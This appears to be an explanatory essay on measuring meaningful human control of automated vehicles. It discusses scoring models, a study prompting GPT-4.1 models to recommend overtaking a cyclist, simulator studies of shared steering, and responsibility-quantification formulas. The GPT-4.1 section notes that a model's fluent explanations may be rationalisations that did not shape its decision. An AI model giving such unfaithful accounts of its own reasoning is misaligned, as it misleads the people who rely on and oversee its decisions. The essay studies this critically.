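Both methods need variables that a computer can read, such as the car's position over time and its distance from the cyclist. To act on a low score, somebody must also be able to adjust the planner. A modular system, with separate components for perception, planning and control, makes this possible.

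Some researchers now use vision-language models, which take images and text and return text, to recommend driving decisions. The output often includes a fluent explanation, but this may be a rationalisation that had no influence on the decision, and there is no intermediate score to check it against. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines only the model's inputs and outputs. It presents the same scene with and without a set of human reasons in the instructions and counts how often the model recommends overtaking.

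The two Delft papers disagree slightly about whether the earlier approach works with driving systems trained as a single network. The path-ranking paper says its method could, since it scores only the paths a system outputs. *CARE-Drive* says the earlier methods depend on intermediate information that such systems do not expose. Both positions are reasonable, because the method can score the output of a network that produces a path but not that of a model that produces only the word "overtake".

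The scene again shows a car behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines. The model received a dashboard image from a driving simulator and a description that included speeds, distances and the 24 seconds the car had already spent following the cyclist. Every version of the instructions made the model the decision-maker for an automated vehicle. One version added 13 categories of reasons drawn from the expert interviews, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness. It put avoiding physical harm first and gave principles for weighing the other reasons. It did not include the fact that a clear majority of the experts had recommended overtaking here.

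The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. Some instructions also asked the model to reason step by step ("chain of thought") or to explore the two options as separate branches ("tree of thought"). The table shows how many times each model recommended overtaking in 30 runs.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
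| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role, reasons and chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role, reasons and tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, no model ever recommended overtaking, even when the instructions asked for chain-of-thought or tree-of-thought reasoning. When given the reasons, GPT-4.1 moved to the experts' preferred answer, while the smallest model mostly stayed behind the cyclist. The researchers left out newer models such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and access, so the figures describe an older generation of models, though the test would work on any model.

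### How the decisions varied with the traffic

A system that tracks reasons should respond to changes in the facts as well as to a list of reasons. Suryana and colleagues therefore varied the traffic around the cyclist and the permitted length of the explanation. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1, with the reasons and tree of thought, recommended overtaking, again out of 30 runs.

| Scene | No limit on explanation | A few sentences |
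|---|---|---|
| No other traffic | 23 | 29 |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 28 | 0 |
| Car waiting behind | 12 | 1 |

With no limit on the explanation, an oncoming car did not make the model more cautious. The rise from 23 to 28 could be chance, and 8.5 seconds is a longer margin than drivers typically leave when they overtake a cyclist. Suryana and colleagues count the 28 as agreement with the experts and chose tree of thought partly for that reason, but the experts had judged a scene with an empty oncoming lane.

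They then ran GPT-4.1 with tree of thought 30 times on each of the 120 combinations of five factors: the oncoming gap (five values), the following time (three values), whether there was a car behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and whether the explanation was long or short. The results below come from a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome.

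At the shortest oncoming gap of 1.7 seconds, with the other factors at their starting values and no limit on the explanation, the estimated chance of overtaking was 12.4%. It rose to 74.3% at the longest gap of 8.5 seconds. A car behind raised the starting figure to 34.9%, and a hurried passenger lowered it to 5.6%. Following the cyclist for 24 seconds instead of 12 made no significant difference. Asking for a short explanation cut the figure to 0.2%. (The starting estimate is probably too high, since the observed rates at 1.7 seconds were close to zero. The percentages are more useful for comparing factors than for predicting behaviour.)

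The response to the oncoming gap is the best evidence of tracking in the study, because a longer gap is a good reason to consider a pass safe. The response to the passenger is the opposite of what tracking would predict, since being in a hurry is a reason to overtake. The lack of response to following time also weakens the case for tracking, because long following annoys the driver and makes the cyclist uncomfortable, and these were supposed to be the main reasons for crossing the line.

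Suryana and colleagues interpret the effect of a car behind as a response to social pressure, which also makes human drivers more likely to overtake. Social pressure does not explain their earlier results from a scene with no oncoming traffic, where a car behind had the opposite effect. It reduced the number of recommendations to overtake from 23 to 12, and from 29 to 1 when the explanation had to be short.

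### Tracking or sensitivity to wording

*CARE-Drive* cannot show whether a model changes its decision because the instructions contain good reasons or because they contain a long passage suggesting that rules are flexible. The study always supplied all 13 reasons together and never tried a different set, a paraphrase or an irrelevant text of the same length. A closer test of the tracking condition would have kept the format but changed the content, for instance by ranking legal compliance above comfort and efficiency, and checked whether the model then stayed behind.

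The researchers claim a systematic association between reasons and decisions, but not a causal relationship, and say the test does not show whether the model represents or uses the reasons internally. They accept that the results may depend on how the prompt words the reasons, and propose trying other wordings. They also note that they chose the reasoning strategy for its agreement with the experts, which may have made the model look more responsive than it is.

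This is too modest in one respect. When the researchers added a text and held everything else fixed, GPT-4.1 went from 0 to 20 recommendations out of 30, so the text caused the change. Elsewhere the paper describes its purpose as testing causal influence. It is still unknown which property of the text was responsible.

The effect of explanation length is more direct evidence about wording. Asking for only a few sentences gives the model no information about the road, the law or anyone's interests, yet it changed the odds of overtaking more than the whole range of oncoming gaps did. At the longest gap, it would reduce the estimated chance of overtaking from 74% to about 4%. This may reflect a limit on ability rather than a quirk of phrasing, since a short answer leaves the model less room to reason. In either case, a car does not reliably track human reasons if it responds to them only when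 its software is allowed to write a long answer.

The model could also be too slow. In the scene with an oncoming car, its unrestricted answers took almost 20 seconds on average, by which time the traffic would have changed. The driving test in the simulator therefore used short explanations, which took about 4 to 6 seconds. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind when another car was coming, as a sensible driver might. But with short explanations the model had almost never recommended overtaking in front of an oncoming car, however large the gap, so this result is little evidence that it weighs reasons against one another.

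### Whether reasons have to become numbers

In a proposition accompanying the dissertation, Suryana claims that designing automated vehicles to respond to human reasons requires mechanisms to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. The supervision and path-ranking studies show that a simulated planner can use quantified reasons, and that doing so makes conflicts between a driver and a traffic rule visible at each moment, but they do not show that these mechanisms are necessary.

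The expert interviews in the same dissertation also suggest that reasons will be harder to quantify well than these formulas make it appear. Suryana found that reasons overlap and depend on context, rather than behaving like fixed values or isolated cost terms. The path-ranking study, however, assigns each person one reason with a fixed weight. Suryana acknowledges that nobody has yet built the experts' order of priorities into such a model.

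*CARE-Drive*, which is not part of the dissertation, is almost a counterexample. Its 13 reasons completely changed GPT-4.1's decisions in the basic scene, though none had a number attached. The researchers needed numbers only to vary the traffic and count the results. A defender of the proposition could fairly reply that designers do not want such an erratic response. An engineer who disliked how the path-ranking method treats cyclists could shorten the 8-metre limit and calculate the effect on every path, but getting GPT-4.1 to respond sensibly to a hurried passenger would require rewording the instructions and running the tests again.

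## Can reasons and responsibility be put on a scale?

Recalculating every path after a change to the 8-metre limit is useful only if the scores mean something. Supporters of descriptive evaluation can fairly ask whether a number for "the cyclist's reason" measures anything, and this is the first point on which the two approaches differ. The two sides overlap, however, since the evaluation cascade also produces numbers, and Calvert and Mecacci, who wrote the 2020 equations, raise some of the strongest doubts about them.

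### The case against numbers

Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that responsibility and reason-responsiveness "are not meant to be quantified", and they expect such ideas always to keep a qualitative element. People who hold an engineer responsible for a crash normally give grounds, such as what the engineer knew and could have changed, but a rating doesn't include those grounds. Two engineers might both deserve a 2 for awareness of responsibility, one because they have never considered the question and the other because they have decided that crashes are the driver's problem. A training course might help the first engineer but would probably do little for the second.

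This objection applies to every number, however it was produced, but only if the number is used alone. An assessor can write two sentences of explanation next to the 2. Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not treat the objection as a prohibition either, and they bring both conditions as close as they can to measurable criteria.

Values also differ between people and change over time, so Calvert and Mecacci think it is unrealistic to expect stable absolute numbers. In their example, one society might allow a driver rushing to the emergency room more freedom than a driver late for work, and another society might not. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports the interviews behind the 13 categories of reasons used in *CARE-Drive*. One expert similarly said that cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States may share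 a commitment to avoiding harm and still behave differently at pedestrian crossings.

Differences in values between countries and decades are a good argument against using one set of weights for all of them. They are a weaker argument against using numbers at all, because a written verdict that a car "respects cyclists" also depends on who wrote it, where and when. Someone who publishes a score can at least state whose values went into it and in which year.

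The lack of a theoretical maximum is the least serious of the doubts, since distance has no maximum either and can still be measured. Calvert and Mecacci explain that there is no maximum because people's reasons nearly always conflict to some extent, so a car that fully satisfies one person will disappoint another. The lack of a maximum does rule out claims such as "this car is 80% under human control", because nobody can say what the 80% is a share of.

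The 2020 model does not quite stay within this limit. Its equations limit both the safety reason and tracing to a maximum of 1, so once a car reaches the maximum for safety, leaving the cyclist more room does not raise its safety score. The theory of meaningful human control does not require either maximum.

### Comparing one version with the next

Given their own doubts, Calvert and Mecacci settle for comparing one person with another, or a system with how it was earlier, other things being equal. Patients often make this kind of comparison when they tell a doctor that their pain is worse than yesterday, without knowing how many units of pain they have.

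Much of what a manufacturer needs to know is whether the new version is better than the old one. Relative comparison works well for this as long as only one thing changes. But if a software update makes the car respond better to cyclists and also makes it harder for anyone to understand when the automation will disengage, it has improved tracking but weakened tracing. Somebody then has to judge whether the gain outweighs the loss.

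Engineers can answer that a car's software contains judgements of this kind whether or not anyone writes them down. A motion planner commonly uses a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path by its drawbacks, and chooses the path with the lowest score. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp explain in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that such a function has to weigh mobility, safety and comfort against one another. Driving faster improves mobility but often reduces safety. Governments implicitly weighed risk against traffic flow when they set urban speed limits, long before cars had software.

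A manufacturer that refuses to say how much delay it will accept to reduce a cyclist's risk therefore still makes that choice, in the code that determines when its cars brake or pull out, and the cyclist cannot inspect that code. There is some reason to worry that the choice would favour passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, which gives manufacturers an incentive to build such cars. IEAI's *autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from an ethics institute in Munich, reports that in the team's simulations a selfish algorithm exposed cyclists to higher risks than the team's own algorithm did.

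The argument from hidden weights is strong for tracking, though it needs some adjustment for a car that runs on a single trained network, where nobody chose the weights and someone would have to infer them from the car's behaviour. The argument does not show which weights are right, and it gives almost no support for putting numbers on tracing. A planner has to trade seconds against metres, but a moving car never has to trade an engineer's moral awareness against anything, so a company that declines to rate that awareness is not leaving a hidden rating in the car.

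Geisslinger and colleagues quantify a different kind of responsibility. Their planner gives each road user a value from 0 to just below 1 for how far that person created the risk, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, and then gives the risk to that person less weight. The value never reaches 1, because the planner would then ignore the risk to that person. The number affects how a car treats a pedestrian who runs into the road, but it does not help anyone decide who should be held responsible for what the car does.

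### What the arithmetic assumes

Whether it makes sense to add, average or multiply scores depends on what the scores mean. Places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show who came before whom but not by how much, so the highest, lowest and middle places are meaningful, but an average may mislead. Temperature in degrees Celsius forms an interval scale, on which every step is the same size. Differences and averages make sense there, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Multiplying scores or saying "twice as much" requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as metres and seconds do.

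Ratings from 0 to 5 are ordinal unless shown otherwise, and nobody has shown that, in rating how well someone understands a car, the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. An assessor can test how much this matters by giving the levels different numbers in the same order and checking whether the conclusion changes.

Which of two systems has the higher mean rating can depend on how the scale is numbered. The dual-mode vehicle's figures, treated here as four separate ratings, are 5, 4, 2 and 2, which give a mean of 3.25. A second system rated 3 for everything has a lower mean, 3. If a rater thinks the most important difference is between a 2 and a 3, and renumbers the bottom of the scale so that a 2 becomes a 1, the first system's mean falls to 2.75 and the second is ahead. If the systems are compared by their lowest rating instead, the second is ahead under both numberings.

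The cascade uses only the highest and lowest ratings, so it mostly avoids arithmetic that the ratings cannot support. It still assumes that a 2 for understanding is worse than a 4 for human involvement, but ordinal scales do not guarantee that ratings of different qualities are comparable. Written descriptions of each rating would help if their author tried to make a 2 equally serious for every aspect.

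The equations start with better inputs, because distance, speed and time all have true zeros, but the resulting score does not automatically keep this advantage. Converting a 60 cm gap into a safety reason of 0.64 requires choosing a curve, and another reasonable curve would give a different number.

The harm score that Geisslinger and colleagues use has a stronger empirical basis. They calculate it from the masses and speeds of the two road users and the angle and area of impact, and fit the formula to American crash records so that the score reflects the probability of a serious injury. A score of 0.4 therefore means that a serious injury is roughly twice as likely as at 0.2, which other researchers can check against new crashes. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave open whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. Crash records are evidence of how often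 each happens, but they provide no basis for comparing the two.

To fine-tune a design, a designer needs only a score that ranks the options correctly. In the cyclist-overtaking model, leaving more room and slowing down can improve safety by the same amount. If somebody renumbers the safety score but keeps its order, the two changes still come out equal because they lead to the same value, and the same combination of gap and speed is still the safest. Calvert and Mecacci's modest reply is therefore stronger than they claim. The difficulty starts when the designer adds the safety score to a score for something else.

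### Four ratings and three ways to combine them

The table applies three rules to the two systems above and to two possible improvements of the first. Ratings are divided by 5 before they are multiplied, so the product in the first row is 1 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4.

| Operation, involvement, understanding, awareness | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 2 | 2 | 3.25 | 0.128 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.130 |
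| 5, 5, 2, 2 (more involvement) | 2 | 3.50 | 0.160 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 (more understanding) | 2 | 3.50 | 0.192 |

The system with four 3s is clearly better than the one with 5, 4, 2 and 2 when they are compared by their minimum ratings. It is worse by the mean or the sum (12 against 13), and the two are almost equal by the product (about 0.13 for both). The ratings are the same in each comparison, so the disagreement comes entirely from the rule used to combine them.

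The rules also reward manufacturers for different improvements. With the mean, a company gains as much from increasing involvement, where the system was already good, as from improving understanding, where it was weak. With the product, improving understanding gains it about twice as much. With the minimum, neither change raises the score because awareness is still 2, so the company might reasonably complain that it fixed half the problem and received no credit.

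Choosing among these rules means taking a moral position on whether excellent steering can make up for drivers who do not understand their car. It can under the mean, but not under the minimum. Under the product it can only partly, since any zero makes the whole score zero.

The product also has technical drawbacks. If the same scale ran from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, the first system would have ratings of 6, 5, 3 and 3, and the second would have four 4s. Their products would be 270 and 256, so the first system would move ahead just because the numbering starts at 1. Splitting aspects into finer ones also lowers the result. Four ratings of 4 out of 5 multiply to 0.41, while eight multiply to 0.17.

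Moral philosophers have argued about similar rules for sharing out benefits and burdens, and Geisslinger and colleagues build several of them into one planner. A utilitarian rule minimises the average risk to everybody on the road. Another, derived from John Rawls's theory of justice, minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. A third penalises unequal risks. Suppose one path exposes three people to risks of 1, 1 and 10 units, and another exposes each of them to 5. The first path has the lower average risk, but the second spreads risk more equally. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough, so they add the penalties together and have to choose how much weight to give each one.

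They also set a maximum acceptable risk. The planner rejects any path above it as long as a valid alternative exists, no matter how much time the path would save. A weighted sum cannot do this reliably, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh even a heavy penalty for breaking a rule. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* suggests that giving dominant weight to regulation reflects deontological ethics, the view that some rules bind us whatever the outcome. A fixed limit is closer to that view, though even this one no longer applies when no valid path is left.

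### Two thirds of the marks with nobody responsible

The 2020 model calculates control by adding a tracking score and a tracing score. Tracking is itself the sum of scores for two reasons, safety and travel time. The safety score cannot exceed 1, and the travel-time score, which has no formal cap, stays just below 1 with the published settings. Tracking can therefore reach about 2, while tracing can reach 1. A system with the highest tracking score but no tracing would get about two thirds of the maximum control score. According to the theory, however, it would not be under meaningful human control, because both tracking and tracing are necessary.

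Despite the equal weights, tracking in effect counts double because it is the sum of two reasons, and each added reason would make responsibility count for less. If each of the experts' 13 categories had a score of up to 1, tracking could reach 13, and a system with full marks for tracking but none for tracing would get 93% of the maximum.

The theory itself is evidence against adding the two conditions, though Calvert and Mecacci knew of none. Their reason for multiplying knowledge by capacity applies equally to these conditions, since both are necessary. Their simulated car's overtaking rule already multiplies the safety reason by tracing. If tracing were zero, the car would never pull out, yet its control score could still be fairly high because the score adds the two conditions.

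Using the score only for comparisons does not solve this. Suppose the update described earlier raises tracking from 1.2 to 1.6 and lowers tracing from 0.6 to 0.3. The sum rises from 1.8 to 1.9, but the product falls from 0.72 to 0.48. Whether control rose or fell therefore depends on whether the two scores are added or multiplied.

A simple remedy is for manufacturers to report tracking and tracing separately instead of combining them. An update that improves both is better under any sensible rule, but the manufacturer would have to justify in words an update that improves one at the expense of the other. The problem with this particular sum is no reason to avoid using numbers for either condition.

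Adding up reasons is easier to justify within tracking. People accept a little risk in order to arrive, and one of the interviewed experts pointed out that a car allowed to take no risk might never move. A sum with a limit on risk describes that attitude reasonably well. But it would be wrong to add tracking and tracing together in the same way, because a pleasant journey does not make up for having nobody who can be held responsible for the car.

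### Whose reasons, and who decides

Researchers have to define what counts as a reason before they can rate or calculate how well a car responds to reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that they have been tracking the wrong thing. A motivating reason is a state of mind, typically a belief together with a desire, that leads someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. The two can differ when people make mistakes.

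For example, a driver wants to change lanes and believes the next lane is clear, but a motorcyclist is in the blind spot. The driver has a motivating reason to move over, while the motorcyclist's presence is a normative reason to stay in the current lane. A car that tracked the driver's intention would hit the motorcyclist.

Veluwenkamp starts from the theories of responsibility on which meaningful human control is based. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons but cannot respond to the good (normative) reasons for stopping, which is why these theories say that the person lacks control. If tracking is to be justified by these theories, it must concern normative reasons, as they do. The broad definition of reasons that Santoni de Sio and colleagues use does not distinguish normative from motivating reasons.

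This distinction affects both the qualitative and the quantitative approach. When a Tesla owner says in an interview that a manoeuvre felt unsafe, the researcher learns about a motivating reason. The desired speed in the cyclist equations also represents what a driver wants. Neither shows what the car has good reason to do. Sensors can't detect normative reasons directly, so designers who accept Veluwenkamp's view would still have to ask people and argue about the answers. They would treat a driver's wishes as evidence that might be mistaken, which seems sensible whether or not one accepts the view.

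The scoring methods face a harder problem if a normative reason is the same for everyone, as many moral theories hold. The path-ranking method gives the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist a weight each but counts safety only under the cyclist. If safety is a reason for everyone, it should arguably count under all three, and giving people equal weights would then no longer give reasons equal weights. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* shows that reasons are also hard to assign to one owner in practice. It links compliance with traffic law to lawmakers, other road users and designers, depending on whether the reason concerns the rules, visible behaviour or the software.

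Veluwenkamp sees two ways to keep reasons tied to particular people. Supporters of meaningful human control could deny that moral reasons are the same for everyone, but they would then have to reject many versions of consequentialism. Or they could track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would need a new justification for doing so. If tracing alone determines who is responsible, as Veluwenkamp prefers, tracking and tracing are used to assess different things, which is another argument against adding them together.

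None of this determines how much weight a designer should give the cyclist. Suryana accepts that setting weights and acceptable thresholds requires normative judgement, and that regulators could not use the scores without institutional agreement on how to apply them. The reasons in the dissertation come mainly from experts in Western countries, and Suryana suggests also measuring the general public's preferences, for instance by asking people to choose between options. Geisslinger and colleagues say their algorithm could be adjusted to different cultures or even individuals, but that more research is needed on how far this is admissible. Their caution is justified, since a passenger who could set the weights might well choose more protection at the cyclist's expense.

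A qualitative assessment also requires this decision. The researchers who interviewed Tesla owners counted only the expectations of drivers and the manufacturer, so a cyclist's expectations could not affect their verdict on tracking. In the path-ranking method, leaving the cyclist out would at least require a weight of zero, which a regulator could see and question.

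## Do measured quantities match the control that drivers report?

Even if everybody agreed on whose reasons to count and how much weight to give them, the resulting numbers might miss what people mean when they say they control a car. This is the second point on which the two approaches differ, since one relies heavily on what people report and the other on what a computer can record. George and colleagues collected both kinds of data from the same 24 drivers in a simulator and found that the two mostly did not agree.

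### Two ways to share the steering

The drivers wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. They covered 1.4 km of a two-way country road at 50 km/h, a speed they could not change, and had to overtake nine slower vehicles while others came towards them. A simple controller steered the car along a path that the researchers had recorded, and the drivers could override it in two ways.

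Under haptic (touch-based) shared control, the driver and the controller turn the wheel at the same time. The driver feels the controller's steering as a force and can go along with it or push against it, and their combined force steers the car. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. In this experiment, a very light push of 0.2 newton metres on the wheel made the controller stop steering completely. It gradually took over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second. George and colleagues kept both modes basic, without the warning sounds or takeover requests a more advanced system might have.

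Each person drove once manually and eight times with automation, four times in each mode. In every automated drive, the controller at some point failed silently, steering into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed the motorcycle. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver steered away. Drivers were told that the system was still in development and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

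After each automated drive, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. They were about having sufficient control, feeling that the car understood their intentions, understanding the car, working with it, feeling responsible, feeling safe and trusting the car. The first five came from a published list of four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. At the end of the session, the drivers also described situations that had strengthened or weakened each feeling.

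### How the two modes differed

George and colleagues expected shared control to keep drivers more engaged and make their steering smoother. They made eight predictions, and four held.

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the silent failure | Shorter | Confirmed |
| Highest steering force from the driver | Lower | Confirmed |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Confirmed |
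| Number of takeovers | More | Confirmed |
| Conflict between the driver's and controller's forces | Less | No clear difference |
| Changes of steering direction | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Less | No clear difference |
| Distance from the recorded path | More | No clear difference |

Two of the confirmed differences, in the number of takeovers and in reaction time, depend partly on definitions. Under traded control, a takeover began when the driver's push made the controller disengage, and the controller then stayed off for at least a second. Under shared control, each new moment when the driver and controller applied opposing forces counted as a takeover. A driver who pushed, relaxed for half a second and pushed again would have one takeover counted under traded control but could have two counted under shared control. The researchers also used different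 signals to time reactions in the two modes. The longer time to collision is easier to interpret because it means the same thing in both modes.

Drivers' ratings also favoured shared control, with drivers reporting more control, a better understanding of the car, a stronger sense of working together, and more safety and trust. George and colleagues had made no predictions about these differences and present them as exploratory. The two modes did not clearly differ in how well understood or how responsible drivers felt.

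### One confirmed link out of fifteen

The measures and the ratings both suggest that shared control suited these drivers better. However, George and colleagues tested 15 links in which a measure might predict a rating, and confirmed only one. The more the driver and the controller pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34).

In another significant link, drivers who reacted more slowly to the silent failure reported more control, the opposite of what was predicted. None of the measures had the predicted link with working together, understanding the car or feeling responsible.

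With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look significant through luck alone. A common safeguard is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.3%. The link between conflict and feeling understood, with a p-value of 0.1%, is still significant at this threshold, but the link between slow reactions and felt control, at 1.4%, is not and needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

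If drivers who feel more in control really do react later, complacency could explain it, since they may watch less closely. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and more felt control. But their statistical model already adjusts for the difference between the modes. Shared control could speed up everybody's reactions while the drivers who felt most in control in each mode still reacted last, so complacency remains possible. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in control.

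### What the drivers described

The open answers help explain what the drivers were rating. They felt in control when they always had access to the wheel and could easily override the car, and less in control when they felt forces against their intentions or when takeovers were abrupt. Gentle forces helped them work out what the car was about to do, but strong ones felt intrusive. One driver felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and created a crash risk.

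Drivers felt more responsible in dangerous situations and when they distrusted the car, and less responsible on quiet, straight roads. Shared control could make drivers feel less responsible when they felt forced into a movement, as could traded control when they were no longer physically steering.

Even so, ratings for responsibility were fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues infer that telling drivers about their responsibility was enough for them to accept it, even where the system's limitations might have made it hard to fulfil. An assessor relying on this rating would have found moral awareness in both modes without learning whether the drivers could fulfil their responsibility.

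Two researchers independently sorted the answers into factors that raised or lowered each feeling. They agreed on 38 of 57 items (66.67%) and resolved the other 19 by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.20, which normally means that coders agreed less often than expected by chance. Kappa understates the agreement here because the coders never both marked an item as absent, and kappa can mislead when almost all items fall into one category. Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, was moderate at 0.54.

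### Feeling understood by a recorded path

The one confirmed link is hard to interpret because the controller took no account of drivers' reasons. As George and colleagues point out, its settings were fixed and it always aimed for the recorded path. A driver whose preferred line past a slow vehicle happened to match that path would meet little resistance and might give the car a high rating for understanding, while a driver with different habits would have to steer against the controller and might give it a low one.

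Tracking depends on what would have happened if the driver's reasons had been different. This controller would have aimed for the same path, so a high rating shows that the driver and the recording matched, but not that the controller responded to the driver. The car as a whole could still respond, but only because the driver could turn the wheel.

Steering conflict does not measure tracking either. It occurs only when the driver and the controller push in opposite directions. A driver who has fallen asleep would therefore get a perfect score, even as the car heads for the motorcyclist.

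George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding by carefully tuning the steering, without making the car intelligent or adaptive. This could make a car more pleasant to drive, but a manufacturer could also improve its ratings by softening the wheel while the software remained just as unresponsive to where the driver wanted to go.

### Calculating a person's share

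Steering forces show how a driver and a car interact, but not how much the driver contributes to the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate that contribution. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. When the automation gives advice and the person makes the final decision, the formula is:

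human share = uncertainty about the person's action once the advice is known ÷ uncertainty about it beforehand

In an invented example, a driver has to decide whether to brake, and a collision warning sounds on half of these occasions. The driver goes along with the system 95% of the time, whether it is sounding or silent. Before anyone knows what the warning did, the driver is as likely to brake as not, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once they know, the remaining uncertainty is:

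−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) = 0.29 bits

The driver's share is therefore 29%. It would be 72% for a driver who went along with the system 80% of the time, and 0% for one who always did.

Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires a person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. They applied the measure to a weapon system whose operator makes the final decision on every target. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of causal responsibility fell below 20%. An operator can have full authority and still contribute little, which is why Douer and Meyer call simple demands for a human in the loop "misleading and futile". Their calculation assumes that the operator knows the automation's abilities and uses its advice rationally, and that neither changes over time.

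The share rises when the operator and the designers disagree about how bad different errors are. When the automation was three times as good as the operator, a large disagreement raised the share from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%, because the operator had reason to ignore good advice based on the designers' priorities.

A high share does not necessarily mean good control. A driver who ignored the warning and tossed a coin to decide whether to brake would have a share of 100%, because the warning would not help predict the braking. A driver who always braked at the right moment, given a warning that was always right, would have a share of 0, even if they would have braked just as well without it. The formula measures only what the driver adds to the automation, whether through skill or chance.

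It also describes an average over many events, but a crash investigator usually wants to know about one. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, developed three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction.

### Calculated, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people's actual and felt contributions follow the calculated ones. They asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors and decide whether rectangles on a screen were defective. Defective rectangles tended to be longer. An aid gave advice by showing a red or green light. Half of the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one. Each student used both an accurate aid and a less accurate one.

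In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard version with two accurate aids. One was so cautious that it wrongly flagged 65% of the good items. The table covers both experiments. The calculated share is what a perfectly rational person would have, and the felt share is an average of three ratings from 1 to 7.

| Student's own accuracy | Aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt share |
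|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate but over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the correlation was 0.98 between the calculated and measured shares, and 0.94 between the measured and felt shares. Both are far stronger than any correlation in the simulator study, partly because they are based on group averages, which smooth out differences between individuals, whereas George and colleagues analysed single drives. Douer and Meyer also varied the abilities of the students and the aids widely, so there was a large effect to notice.

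The shares differed despite the correlation of 0.98. Students with low accuracy should have left almost everything to the accurate aid, keeping a share of only 12%, but their measured share was 46%. They overestimated their own ability and did worse than the aid would have done alone. As a result, the factory would have shipped more defective goods or scrapped more good ones.

The students' reports were also narrower than the drivers'. The students answered the three questions about how far they had relied on the aid and whether they could have managed without it. Their answers describe how much they felt they contributed, which is easier to match with a causal measure than a driver's feeling of being responsible. Even so, their opinion of the aid accounted for more of the effect than their measured contribution did, so they seem to have judged their own part largely by how good they thought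 the aid was.

The simulator study tested the opposite situation, in which drivers had to correct failing automation. George and colleagues suggest studying cases where the automation is better than the driver, such as emergency braking. Douer and Meyer's results suggest that drivers would interfere too much in those cases.

### Counting the moves that one car leaves another

Douer and Meyer divide an outcome between a person and a machine, but road users also affect one another. None of them can choose to do nothing, since a car that stands still in a lane has an effect too. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure this influence by counting the safe moves that one road user leaves another:

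score = (safe moves under the default − safe moves left) ÷ safe moves under the default

The default is the move that a norm prescribes for the first road user. A score of 1 means the first road user has left the second no safe move, and 0 means the first has had no more effect than the norm allows. A negative score means the first has left more room than the norm requires.

In the paper's simplest case, two cars stand one behind the other on a single-lane grid, and both can move forwards or backwards. If the rear car stays put, which is the default, the front car has six safe moves. If the rear car moves one square closer, the front car has five, and the score is (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or 0.17. If the rear car backs away one square, the front car has seven, and the score is −0.17.

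Now suppose the norm is for both cars to advance two squares. The front car would then have only four safe moves by default. If the rear car advances one square instead, the front car again has five, but the score is now (4 − 5) ÷ 4, or −0.25. The move that counted as assertive under the earlier norm now counts as courteous. Whoever writes the norm therefore has a lot of influence over who appears responsible, much like whoever sets the weights in the path-ranking method.

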